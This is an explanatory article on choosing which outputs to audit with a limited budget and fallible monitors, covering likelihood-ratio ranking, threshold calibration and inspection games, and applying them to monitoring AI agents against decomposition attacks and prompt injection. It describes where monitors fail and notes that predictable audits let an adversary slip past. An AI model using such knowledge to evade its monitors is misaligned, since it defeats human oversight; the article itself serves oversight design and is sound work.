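# Statistical and game-theoretic methods for allocating limited audits with imperfect monitors

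## The problem of spending a limited number of audits

Audit allocation is the problem of choosing which items to examine closely when there are far too many to examine them all. Tax agencies face it with returns, hospitals with staff access to patients' records, and AI companies with the work their systems produce. An *output* is any item that may need checking, such as a tax return, a transaction or an AI system's answer. An *audit* is an expensive check that reveals whether an output is harmful. A *monitor* is a cheap and fallible check, usually automatic, that gives the output a score or a flag. The *designer*, the party that sets the audit rule, has to decide how much to rely on the monitor when choosing which outputs to audit.

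Several bodies of theory apply to that decision, and their recommendations conflict. Statistical theory supports auditing the outputs that look worst. Game theory supports making the choice partly random, because anyone who can predict the audits can avoid them. Survey sampling theory supports using some audits on outputs that nobody suspects, because otherwise the designer never learns how much harm the monitor misses.

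### Why overseers ration close checking

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the United States tax agency, closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to *Compliance presence*, a section of its annual data book. It processed 271.4 million tax returns and other forms that year, or roughly 545 for every audit closed. The ratio is inexact because an audit that closes in one year can concern a return from an earlier one. The agency also reports that filings rose over a decade while its resources for examinations shrank. It audits some income groups much more often than others. For tax year 2021, it examined 6.6% of individual taxpayers who reported income of $10 million or more, and 0.9% of those who reported between $1 million and $5 million.

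AI companies ration audits far more severely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects figures that the developer Anthropic has published about the AI agents working inside the company. Each week, automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did), or one to two in every thousand, and people review about 50. That is one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million of all transcripts. The monitors narrow the set of transcripts to consider, but somebody must still choose which of the flagged ones to review.

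This is largely because close investigations are expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) gives the cost of one, in which the research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined how OpenAI's agents behaved during an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The material consisted of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. The investigators had planned two days on site but needed six, and the AI-assisted part of the analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits.

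Audits are limited by reviewers' attention as well as by money. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a human reviewer with one that refers five hundred. In its model, each referral tires the reviewer slightly and makes unthinking approval more likely, so safety peaks well before every action is referred and then declines. The model was run on scored data without human subjects, so the result gives a reason to expect such a peak but can't locate it for any real team. Most audit theory leaves out reviewer fatigue and assumes a fixed number of audits, each of which reveals the truth.

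### An example with 10,000 outputs

Suppose a designer has 10,000 outputs, of which 20 are harmful, and can pay for 200 audits. The *base rate*, the share of outputs that are harmful, is 0.2%. The *budget*, the total the designer can spend on checking, is the cost of 200 audits, enough to audit 2% of the outputs.

With no information about which outputs are suspicious, the designer can only pick at random. Each output then has a 2% chance of an audit, and the average number of harmful outputs caught is

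$$20 \times \frac{200}{10{,}000} = 0.4.$$

The average makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the chance of using every audit and finding none of the 20 harmful outputs is close to $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%. To catch half of the harmful outputs on average, the designer would need 5,000 audits.

Ijiri and Kaplan (1969), in *The Four Roles of Sampling In Auditing*, make the same observation about accounts. If 2% of the items in a ledger contain errors, a random sample of 100 will contain two of them on average, and drawing it takes no auditing skill. For the 10,000 outputs, the corresponding average from random sampling is 0.4, and a monitor is useful to the extent that it helps the designer find more than that.

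### What a monitor contributes

A monitor's *score* rates how suspicious an output looks, for instance 93 on a scale from 0 to 100. A *threshold* is the score above which an output is flagged, for instance 90. Under a *threshold rule*, the designer audits every flagged output.

Two rates describe how accurately the monitor flags outputs. The *true-positive rate* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags. If it flags 16 of the 20, the rate is 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. If it flags 499 of the 9,980, the rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, and raising it does the reverse, so the designer cannot improve one rate by moving the threshold without worsening the other.

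Of the monitor's 515 flags, 499 (about 97%) are false alarms, even though these rates sound respectable. The base rate is low, so 5% of the very large harmless group outnumbers 80% of the tiny harmful one. The budget also covers fewer than half of the flags.

The monitor is valuable all the same. If the designer draws the 200 audits at random from the 515 flagged outputs, they catch

$$16 \times \frac{200}{515} \approx 6.2$$

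harmful outputs on average, about fifteen times the no-skill figure. The gain comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which says how many times more probable a reading is for a harmful output than for a harmless one. For a flag from this monitor it is 80% divided by 5%, or 16.

The calculation has two weaknesses. First, the monitor did not flag four harmful outputs, so a designer who audits only flagged outputs will not find them, whatever the budget. Second, the calculation assumes that running the monitor uses none of the budget. If each monitor call used a hundredth of the budget needed for an audit, scoring all 10,000 outputs would use 100 of the 200 units.

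### Four aims for one budget

So far we have measured success by the number of harmful outputs caught. Designers often have other goals, and the best set of audits depends on the goal. Ijiri and Kaplan distinguished four purposes of an accountant's sample by asking what the ideal sample would be for each.

*Corrective* sampling aims to find errors to correct, so its ideal sample contains as many errors as possible. *Preventive* sampling aims to deter, so it should leave the people under audit as uncertain as possible about where the auditor will look next. *Protective* sampling guards against a disastrous loss by covering as much of the total value as it can. Ijiri and Kaplan note that auditors check large items even where extra internal controls make errors in them less likely. *Representative* sampling aims to estimate how common errors are, so its ideal sample has exactly the error rate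 of the whole population. If that rate is 2%, a sample of 100 items with two errors is ideal for the estimate, even though it finds few errors to correct.

Their worked example shows how much the aims conflict. An auditor can check 300 of 10,000 customer accounts. Half the accounts are high value and half are low value. Half belong to a type with a high error rate, and half to one with a quarter of that rate. Each of the four combinations holds 2,500 accounts.

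| Aim | Where the 300 audits go |
|---|---|
| Catch the most errors | All to high-error accounts |
| Deter errors and fraud | At random across all four groups |
| Limit the worst loss | All to high-value accounts |
| Estimate the error rate | 200 to high-error accounts, 100 to low-error accounts |

The two-to-one split suits estimation because an estimate is most precise when the auditor samples each group in proportion to its standard deviation. When errors are rare, a group with four times the error rate has about twice the standard deviation. The auditor must then calculate each group's error rate separately and average the two, because pooling the 300 results would overstate the overall error rate.

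Ijiri and Kaplan do not give error rates for the case. At plausible rates of 4% and 1%, the corrective plan finds 12 errors on average and the estimation plan finds 9. Random audits find 7.5, as do audits of high-value accounts if the auditor draws them evenly from both error types. An auditor who aims for deterrence or protection therefore finds over a third fewer errors than one who follows the corrective plan.

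Catching and deterring are especially easy to confuse, because a count of catches seems to measure both. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) discusses ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus points out that a single inspector would have brought in more than one salary in fines, since many passengers would travel without a ticket. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay, and the fines would fall to zero. A low number of catches can therefore come from either successful deterrence or poor detection.

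Avenhaus ranks the aims for arms-control treaties. The inspector's payoff is 0 if the inspected state complies, $-a$ if it cheats and the inspector detects it, and $-c$ if it cheats undetected, with $0 < a < c$. The inspector therefore prefers detecting a violation to missing it, but prefers compliance to both. This ranking is of little use to an overseer when harmful outputs come from honest mistakes, because there is nobody to deter.

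### Terms for an opponent who responds

Deterrence involves another party, the *attacker*, who wants a harmful output to go undetected. A small example introduces the game theory terms for this situation. The attacker must place one harmful output in position A or position B, and the designer can audit only one of the two.

A *payoff* is the value of an outcome to one of the players. For example, the attacker might get $+1$ if the output escapes and $-1$ if the designer finds it. The game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as it does here if the designer gets $-1$ for an escape and $+1$ for a catch. Many real audits are not zero-sum. When a Munich inspector checks a passenger with a valid ticket, the transport company pays for the check and the passenger gains nothing.

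A *best response* is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against what the other player does. If the designer always audits A, the attacker's best response is B, and the designer loses every time. A *mixed strategy* chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, such as by tossing a fair coin to decide between A and B. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In this game, the equilibrium is for both players to toss fair coins. Neither can gain by switching, because A and B are equally good against a coin toss, and the designer catches the output half of the time.

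Under *commitment*, the designer fixes and announces an audit rule, and the attacker then responds to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The designer might announce that a coin toss decides each audit but keep the results secret. *Audit Games* (2013) applies the idea to a hospital that audits its employees' access to health records, where an employee may learn the policy by watching the auditors or by reading it. In the two-position game, the designer loses nothing by announcing the coin toss, but announcing "always A" would let the attacker choose the other position without risk of an audit.

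### Three views of where harmful outputs come from

The statistical view assumes that the 20 harmful outputs arise at a steady rate and that the distribution of their scores stays the same whatever the designer does. Under this assumption, the designer should audit the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios. This policy is based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem about the most powerful test at a given false-alarm rate.

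The game-theoretic view assumes that an opponent has placed the 20 harmful outputs where the audit rule seems least likely to reach them, so the designer should randomise, as in the inspection games that arms-control analysts began to study in the 1960s. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) derives a randomised policy for auditors who can each examine only certain kinds of violation, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) has the designer commit to a strategy against several different agents at once. The statistical quantities remain in use. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, present inspection as a statistical hypothesis test extended to include an opposing player.

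The measurement view assumes figures that nobody has measured yet, such as the 20 harmful outputs and the 80% of them that the monitor flags. Audits aimed only at suspicious outputs give a distorted picture of the rest, so some audits should go to a random sample. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS examines about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year to estimate unpaid tax, separately from the audits it aims at risky returns. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases once an AI agent is in use.

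## The statistical view: audit where the evidence is strongest

The statistical view treats each output as a small hypothesis test. The output is either harmless or harmful, and the monitor's reading is the only evidence. Auditing a harmless output is a false alarm, and skipping a harmful one is a miss. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), Neyman and Pearson looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep mistakes rare in the long run, rather than trying to establish whether any single hypothesis is true. A designer with 10,000 outputs is in a similar position, since no rule that fits within the audit limit will be right about all of them. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They compared it to asking whether it is worse for a court to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one, which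 depends partly on whether the penalty is death or a fine.

### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose the designer counts every audited output as flagged, fixes a false-positive rate, and wants the highest true-positive rate at that level, meaning the largest share of harmful outputs audited. According to the lemma, the best rule based on the monitor's readings audits every output whose likelihood ratio is above some cutoff $c$, none below it, and a random share of those exactly at $c$.

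To see why, take the 10,000 outputs again, 20 of them harmful, and a monitor that sorts them into three score bands.

| Band | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | Likelihood ratio | Chance that an output in the band is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 (40%) | 50 (0.5%) | 80 | 13.8% |
| Middle | 6 (30%) | 449 (4.5%) | 6.7 | 1.3% |
| Low | 6 (30%) | 9,481 (95%) | 0.32 | 0.06% |

Suppose a rule audits part of the middle band while leaving part of the high band unaudited. Removing enough middle-band audits to avoid 10 false alarms means missing $10 \times 6/449 \approx 0.13$ harmful outputs on average. Adding high-band audits until they produce 10 false alarms catches $10 \times 8/50 = 1.6$ on average. The total number of false alarms stays the same, and the gain is about twelve times the loss. A similar swap improves any rule that audits a band with a lower ratio of harmful outputs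 to false alarms while leaving part of a higher-ratio band unaudited. No such swap is available only when the rule audits each band fully before moving to the one with the next-highest ratio.

The general proof makes all such trades at once. Let $p_1(x)$ be the probability of reading $x$ for a harmful output and $p_0(x)$ its probability for a harmless one. Let $\varphi^*(x)$ be the chance that the likelihood-ratio rule audits an output with reading $x$, and $\varphi(x)$ the chance under some rival rule whose false-positive rate is no higher. Then

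$$\sum_x \big[\varphi^*(x)-\varphi(x)\big]\big[p_1(x)-c\,p_0(x)\big] \ge 0,$$

because no term in the sum is negative. Where the ratio $p_1/p_0$ exceeds $c$, the second bracket is positive, and so $\varphi^*=1$ and the first bracket cannot be negative. Where the ratio is below $c$, the second bracket is negative, but $\varphi^*=0$ and the first cannot be positive. At the cutoff itself the second bracket is zero. Rearranging gives

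$$\sum_x (\varphi^*-\varphi)\,p_1 \;\ge\; c\sum_x (\varphi^*-\varphi)\,p_0 \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left side is the gap between the two true-positive rates, so the rival cannot do better. Stanford's lecture notes *Simple alternatives and the Neyman-Pearson lemma* (2016) give this argument for rules without the random share. In *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems*, Efendi, Dulek and colleagues (2026) state the version with the random share and add that every optimal rule must have this form, except on readings that never occur.

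The lemma fixes the number of false alarms, whereas a designer usually has a fixed number of audits. The ranking comes out the same. If $\pi$ is the base rate and $L$ the likelihood ratio, the chance that an output is harmful is

$$\frac{\pi L}{\pi L + (1-\pi)},$$

which rises with $L$. Working from the top down therefore also gives the most catches per audit.

### Spending the 200 audits

The high band holds about 58 outputs, and the designer audits them all. That leaves 142 audits for the 455 outputs in the middle band, or 31% of them. The average catch is

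$$8 + 0.31 \times 6 \approx 9.9,$$

about half of the harmful outputs for audits of 2% of the total.

Much of this comes from keeping the score instead of reducing it to a flag. If the monitor only flagged everything in the high and middle bands, the designer would have 513 indistinguishable flags, and auditing 200 of them at random would catch about 5.5 harmful outputs. The earlier monitor, which flagged 80% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, allowed 6.2 catches. It flags more of the harmful outputs than the 70% in these two bands, but it is less useful here than the scored monitor because it does not separate the most suspicious outputs from the rest. When the budget is tight, the monitor's accuracy in ranking the most suspicious outputs matters most.

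The random draw in the middle band uses up the rest of the budget. Auditing only the high band would leave 142 audits unused, and auditing the whole middle band as well would take 513. The Stanford notes give a textbook example with 20 coin tosses. A fair coin gives 15 or more heads 2.1% of the time and 14 or more heads 5.8% of the time, so no fixed cutoff has an error rate of exactly 5%. To reach 5%, the test rejects fairness whenever there are 15 or more heads, and at random about 79% of the time when there are exactly 14.

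Scientists tend to dislike this kind of randomisation because a coin flip could decide whether they report that a drug works. *Minimally Discrete and Minimally Randomized p-Values* (2026) also notes that randomising can make results less likely to replicate. These objections are weaker for audits, since somebody has to choose 142 outputs from 455 that look equally suspicious anyway.

But how the designer randomises affects whether the audits stay within budget. Efendi and colleagues point out that the rule is equivalent to choosing at random between two fixed rules. If a single random choice decided the whole batch, the team would have to run 513 audits 31% of the time and 58 otherwise. That averages 200, but a team with a budget of 200 audits couldn't run 513. Drawing 142 outputs from the middle band catches the same number on average and never exceeds the budget.

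This argument does not require audits to be unpredictable. If harmful outputs are no more likely to arrive late in the week than early, the designer could audit the week's first 142 middle-band outputs and do equally well. However, an attacker who noticed this pattern would send harmful outputs later in the week.

### When a raw score is a safe guide

Most monitors produce a score rather than a likelihood ratio. Ranking by raw score is optimal only if the likelihood ratio rises with the score across the whole range. This is true in the three bands, and also when harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width and the harmful curve is centered on a higher score. If the harmful curve is centered on a lower score, the designer should audit the lowest scores. If it might be centered on either side, the Stanford notes show that no single rule is best for both possibilities.

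When scores vary more in one class than in the other, the highest score may not be the strongest evidence of harm. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulate a measurement with mean 0 and variance 1 in one class, and mean 1 and variance 6 in the other. Suppose the class with the larger variance is the harmful one. An output that scores 2 then has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8, while one that scores −3 has a ratio of about 9.7, because harmless outputs almost never score that low. A designer who audits from the highest score down would choose the output that scores 2 over the one that scores −3, despite the stronger evidence against the latter. In practice, harmful outputs with very low scores could be records that look too clean.

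The remedy is to group scores into bands, estimate the ratio in each, and rank the bands by ratio. Estimating the ratios requires confirmed harmful examples, which are scarce when harm is rare. With only 20 harmful outputs, moving two of them from one band to another would change the ratios substantially, but it would not reverse a gap as wide as 80 against 6.7.

### Unequal harms and audit costs

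So far every harmful output has been equally bad and every audit has cost the same. When they differ, the exchange argument still works, but the designer now trades units of cost. The ranking becomes

$$\frac{\text{chance that the output is harmful} \times \text{harm averted}}{\text{cost of the audit}}.$$

A high-band output that would do one unit of harm and takes one unit of budget to audit has an index of 0.138. A middle-band output that takes the same budget but would do 50 units of harm has an index of 0.66, so the designer audits it first. If auditing it takes ten times as long, its index falls to 0.066 and the designer audits the high-band output first. Ijiri and Kaplan's protective sample selected the high-value accounts, whereas this index discounts value by the chance that something is wrong. The ranking is very nearly optimal as long as each audit is small compared with the budget.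 If a few audits are very large, the designer also has to consider which ones fit within the budget.

A related calculation tells the designer how large the budget should be. Statisticians call it the Bayes rule, and Efendi and colleagues give its threshold for any set of error costs and base rates. Suppose an audit costs one unit and prevents $H$ units of harm if the output is harmful. The designer should then audit an output when

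$$L \ge \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{1}{H-1}.$$

With a base rate of 0.2%, the first fraction is 499. If a harmful output does as much damage as 100 audits cost, the cutoff is about 5, so the high and middle bands are worth auditing and the low band is not. If the damage equals the cost of 50 audits, the cutoff is about 10, and only the high band is worth auditing. Auditing everything is worthwhile only when a harmful output does more damage than about 1,580 audits cost.

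Under a fixed budget of 200 audits, the last ones go to the middle band, where it takes about 76 audits to catch one harmful output. If a catch is worth more than that to the designer, the budget is too small. If it is worth less, the designer should stop after the high band and leave the other 142 audits unused.

### Where the base rate matters

A base rate that is the same for every output does not affect the ranking, because it multiplies all the odds by the same number. Suppose only 10 of the 10,000 outputs were harmful. The designer would still audit the whole high band, and then 32% of the middle band instead of 31%, but the number of harmful outputs caught would fall by half, to about 5. An error in the base rate therefore barely affects the choice of audits but badly distorts any estimate of what they will find. It also shifts the Bayes cutoff, which can change the conclusion about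 whether the budget is large enough.

The base rate affects the ranking when it differs between groups that the designer can tell apart. Suppose 2% of one department's outputs are harmful and 0.1% of another's. A middle-band reading in the first department means a 12% chance of harm, and a high-band reading in the second means about 7%. The audit should go to the output from the first department, even though its reading is weaker.

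Training data can also supply a wrong base rate. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* warns that the usual classifier takes its cutoff from the ratio of the two classes in its training sample, which fails when the sample does not mirror the population. If a team trains on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples and treats both kinds of error as equally bad, the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 1, which would mean 513 audits in the three-band example. At the true base rate, the cutoff is a likelihood ratio of 499, which no output reaches. Limiting the false-positive rate avoids the problem, because the designer can then set the cutoff using harmless outputs alone.

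### Setting a threshold from harmless samples

Harmless outputs are easy to collect, so a designer who wants a 5% false-positive rate might score 1,000 of them and set the threshold so that 5% score above it. Tong and colleagues tested the equivalent procedure on 1,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 observations split about evenly between the classes. The true false-positive rate exceeded 5% in roughly half of them. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. The rate in a sample varies randomly around the true rate, so a threshold that gives exactly 5% in the sample has a true rate above 5% about half the time.

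Their solution uses order statistics, which are simply the scores sorted from lowest to highest. The designer scores $n$ harmless outputs that played no part in building the monitor, sorts them, and flags future outputs that score above the $k$-th lowest. Let $\alpha$ be the highest false-positive rate the designer will accept. There is some score that exactly a share $\alpha$ of all harmless outputs exceed. The threshold is too low only if it falls below that score, which requires at least $k$ of the $n$ samples to fall below it. Each sample does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of a threshold that is too low is at most

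$$v(k)=\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^j\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

The designer chooses the smallest $k$ for which $v(k)$ is at most a tolerance $\delta$, such as 5%. The formula does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the type of monitor. In the simulations, thresholds chosen this way stayed within the limit at least 95% of the time.

The safest choice is the highest harmless score, $k=n$. As *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out, if that score cannot meet the tolerance, no other can. This sets a minimum sample size:

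$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

To certify with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is at most 1%, the designer needs at least 299 harmless samples. A limit of 2% needs 149 samples, and a limit of 5% needs 59. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same procedure with looser defaults, a 10% limit and 90% confidence, which need only 22 samples.

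With the minimum of 299 samples, the threshold sits at the highest harmless score, and the true false-positive rate averages about 0.33%. This is a third of the rate the designer was willing to accept, so the monitor misses more harmful outputs than it would at the accepted rate. With 1,000 samples, four harmless scores can lie above the threshold, and the average rate rises to about 0.5%. With 10,000 samples, it is above 0.8%.

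A shortcut is to calibrate on ordinary, unchecked outputs, assuming nearly all are harmless. At a base rate of 0.2%, a sample of 299 has a 45% chance of including at least one harmful output. If harmful outputs tend to score high, any in the sample push the threshold up. The false-positive limit still holds, but the monitor can miss many more harmful outputs.

Tong and colleagues also state a more serious limitation. The guarantee assumes that the samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the outputs the designer will face later. If a new kind of harmless work suddenly changes that distribution, the guarantee may no longer hold.

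The method can cap the miss rate instead, if the designer has enough confirmed harmful cases. Tong and colleagues applied it to records of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded an outbreak. If analysts accepted false alarms on up to 40% of the peaceful cases, the best classifier could limit misses to about 20%, with 90% confidence. An overseer who has confirmed only a handful of harmful outputs can't offer a comparable guarantee.

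### Tied top scores

Calibration cannot fix a monitor that gives its top score to too many harmless outputs. Suppose a monitor scores outputs from 1 to 10 and gives 5% of harmless outputs a 10. Any threshold that flags anything must flag all the 10s, so its false-positive rate is at least 5%. For the 10,000 outputs, this means at least 499 false alarms, but the budget covers only 200 audits. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) calls this lowest possible rate the saturation floor.

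The order-statistic rule flags only scores strictly above the threshold. With a limit of 1%, the threshold is almost certainly 10, the highest possible score, so the monitor flags nothing. This avoids a violation but is unhelpful. If the designer also flags scores equal to the threshold, the guarantee no longer holds.

A lottery among the tied outputs brings the number of audits back to 200, as it did in the middle band. It can't pick out the more suspicious outputs, because every output with a score of 10 has the same likelihood ratio. Finer scores are better. Pramod and colleagues ran most of their monitors five times on each message and averaged the results, so scores on the main prompts moved in steps of 0.2 instead of whole points.

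### A test on AI agents

Pramod and colleagues built their benchmark to compare monitors on two ways of misusing an AI agent, a language model that works in a loop and can use tools such as email and web search. In a *decomposition attack*, the user splits a harmful goal into requests that each look innocent. In a *prompt injection*, the harmful instruction arrives inside something the agent reads, such as an email. A single language model, Gemma 4, completed the benchmark's approximately 6,200 transcripts from published attack scenarios. The transcripts include matching harmless cases, and in the harmless injection cases the malicious instruction remains but the agent ignores it.

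The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models with different prompts. A transcript's score was the highest score of any message in it. They then found how many harmful transcripts each monitor flagged when it could flag no more than 10% of the harmless ones. They also calculated the AUC, the chance that a random harmful transcript scores higher than a random harmless one. A coin toss would get 0.5. The main results with Gemma 4 as the monitor were:

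| What the monitor receives and rates | Decomposition: AUC | Decomposition: caught | Injection: AUC | Injection: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Whole conversation, rated for harmful intent | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | No usable threshold (floor 63%) |
| Whole conversation, rated for the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.99 | 99.7% |
| Quotations extracted from the conversation | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

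The collapse in the second row occurs because a high score is about as probable for a harmless transcript as for a harmful one, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Every injection transcript contains a malicious instruction, and a monitor that rates the conversation for harmful intent gives high scores whether or not the agent obeys. Asking the same model about the agent's action instead restored the difference in scores.

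These results are encouraging about ranking, but they allow a 10% false-positive rate, which would produce 998 false alarms among the 10,000 outputs, about five times the audit budget. The benchmark also makes flags look more reliable than they would be in use, because its harmful transcripts outnumber harmless ones two to one. About 95% of the best injection monitor's flags would be correct in the benchmark, compared with about 2% at a base rate of 0.2%. Pramod and colleagues avoid F1, a popular accuracy measure, for this reason.

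At a false-positive rate of 2%, five of the six combinations of Gemma 4's three main prompts and the two attack types had no usable threshold. The calibration sets, with 58 and 94 harmless transcripts, were also too small to certify that rate with 95% confidence. But a designer could instead audit a random fifth of the flags from the best injection monitor. This would bring the false-positive rate down to 2% and still catch about 20% of the harmful transcripts, ten times as many as audits chosen without a monitor would catch.

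Coarse scores clearly reduced detection in one case. Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers ran on a quarter of the transcripts, gave whole-number scores. On decomposition attacks, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of harmless transcripts and a threshold of 10 flagged none, so only 10 met the limit. At that threshold, the model caught 55% of the attacks, although its AUC was about 0.95, close to that of models that caught over 90%.

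The benchmark also shows that false-positive rates can rise when harmless outputs change. The researchers made transcripts in which the agent goes along with a suspicious series of requests and then refuses at the first harmful step. Monitors that rated the agent's actions, with thresholds set for a 10% false-positive rate on ordinary harmless transcripts, flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts on most models. If such transcripts were common, an overseer would use up the audit budget far sooner than the calibration implied.

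Monitors with high detection rates still often mistimed their flags. Pramod and colleagues marked the stretch of each harmful transcript between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. On decomposition attacks, the best monitor placed its first flag inside that stretch only half the time, and it missed mostly by flagging too early. Of 21 early flags the researchers examined from three monitors, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing message. An early flag is about as good as a punctual one for an auditor who reviews the transcript afterwards, but it is more of a problem for a system that stops the agent automatically.

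All of these transcripts are synthetic, and nobody in them was trying to evade the monitor. Pramod and colleagues accept that good results on the benchmark don't show how a monitor would perform against a deliberate adversary.

### What the designer does not have to know

Ranking by evidence makes the most sense when nobody knows what an opponent wants, or whether there is one. The designer needs to know only how the monitor scores harmful and harmless outputs, not how much an attacker would gain, how much a penalty would hurt, or how closely anyone is watching the auditors. When an AI agent has misunderstood its instructions, those quantities don't exist, and planning for a cunning opponent would put audits in the wrong places.

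The lemma also implies that, as long as the score distributions stay fixed, no rule using the same readings and the same 200 audits can catch more than 9.9 harmful outputs on average. A designer who wants to use some audits for another purpose can compare the expected catches with this maximum. For example, moving 50 audits from the middle band to the low band lowers the average by about 0.6 catches. Without such a move, none of the low band's 9,487 outputs are audited, including the six that are harmful.

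## The game-theoretic view: commit to random audits

If employees knew that nobody audits the low band, those with something to hide would try to keep their harmful outputs in it, and the average of 9.9 catches would no longer hold. The designer can use game theory to work out how often to audit so that a violation isn't worth the risk. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes this problem from quality control, which looks for accidental faults, because an inspection game involves somebody who may want to break the rules and acts strategically.

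### The ticket-inspection game

Avenhaus begins with a passenger who decides whether to buy a ticket and a transport company that decides whether to check. The fare is $f$. A passenger caught without a ticket pays a fine $b$ instead of the fare. Each check costs the company $e$, which is less than $b$. The table gives the company's payoff first and the passenger's second.

| | Passenger pays | Passenger dodges |
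|---|---|---|
| Company checks | $f-e,\; -f$ | $b-e,\; -b$ |
| Company does not check | $f,\; -f$ | $0,\; 0$ |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the company always checks, passengers always pay. Checking then wastes money, so the company stops, passengers start dodging fares, and checking becomes worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each side randomizes with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two actions.

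Let $p$ be the probability of a check. Paying costs the passenger $f$, and dodging costs $pb$ on average. The two are equal when

$$p = \frac{f}{b}.$$

Let $q$ be the probability that the passenger pays. A check costs the company $e$ and brings in the fine with probability $1-q$, so the company is indifferent when $e = b(1-q)$, or

$$q = 1-\frac{e}{b}.$$

Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and a check costs €1.50. The company checks 5% of passengers, and 2.5% of passengers dodge. Out of 10,000 passengers, it checks 500 at a cost of €750. It catches an average of 12.5 of the 250 dodgers, and their fines total €750, which exactly covers the cost of the checks.

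The effect of changing one figure at a time is less intuitive.

| Change | Passengers checked | Passengers dodging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% |
| Fare doubles to €6 | 10% | 2.5% |
| Cost of a check doubles to €3 | 5% | 5% |
| Fine doubles to €120 | 2.5% | 1.25% |

In equilibrium, each side's incentives determine the other side's probability of checking or dodging. A higher fare makes dodging more tempting, but it doesn't lead more people to dodge. If more did, checks would make a profit on average, and the company would check more until dodging no longer saved money. Costlier checks lead to more dodging, because the company needs a higher chance of a fine to justify each check, but they don't reduce how often the company checks.

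Avenhaus reports that the share of passengers checked in Munich was roughly the ratio of fare to fine, yet the fines still fell short of the costs, as the city treasurer had complained. He suggests this was because habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before a check began, and because the inspectors took too little account of differences in how often and when people travel. The first problem could affect any audit programme, since a selection that looks random to the auditors may be predictable to the people they are trying to catch.

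### Announcing the rate

Now suppose the company announces that it will check slightly more than 5% of passengers, and everybody believes it. Dodging then costs slightly more than the fare on average, so all 10,000 passengers pay. The company collects €30,000 in fares and spends about €750 on checks, which leaves about €29,250. It kept the same amount in the equilibrium without an announcement, where it collected €29,250 in fares and broke even on checks. Commitment therefore eliminates dodging with practically no loss of net revenue.

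The company couldn't reach this outcome without the commitment. Once everyone pays, checks only cost money, so a company free to reconsider would cancel them. The designer therefore needs a credible commitment to keep paying for audits even when it expects them to find nothing.

### Missed violations and false alarms

So far we have assumed that every check reveals the truth. If inspectors miss one in five of the dodgers they check, perhaps because of forged tickets, dodging costs only $0.8pb$ on average, and the company must check 6.25% of passengers instead of 5%.

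Avenhaus treats errors more generally in a model of arms-control verification. The inspected state gains $d$ from an undetected violation and loses $b$ if the inspector detects it. Compliance is worth zero. If the inspector misses a violation with probability $\beta$, violating is worth $d\beta - b(1-\beta)$ on average, so the state complies when

$$\beta < \frac{b}{b+d}.$$

If the penalty equals the gain, the inspector can miss up to half of violations and still deter them. If the gain is nine times the penalty, the inspector must detect more than 90%.

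False alarms create a further problem. Suppose the inspector wrongly accuses a compliant state with probability $\alpha$, which costs the inspector $r$ and the state $s$. Verifying a state that is sure to comply then produces nothing but false alarms, so the inspector would rather not verify, and without verification the state would rather violate. Full compliance is no longer an equilibrium. As long as verification would make the state prefer compliance, both sides mix, and the probability $x$ of a violation satisfies

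$$\frac{1}{x} = 1+\frac{c-a}{r}\times\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}.$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the inspector's losses from a detected and an undetected violation. If the monitor detects 80% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant cases, and $c-a$ is ten times the cost of a false alarm, the state violates about 0.6% of the time. As in the ticket game, the state's own stakes do not affect this probability.

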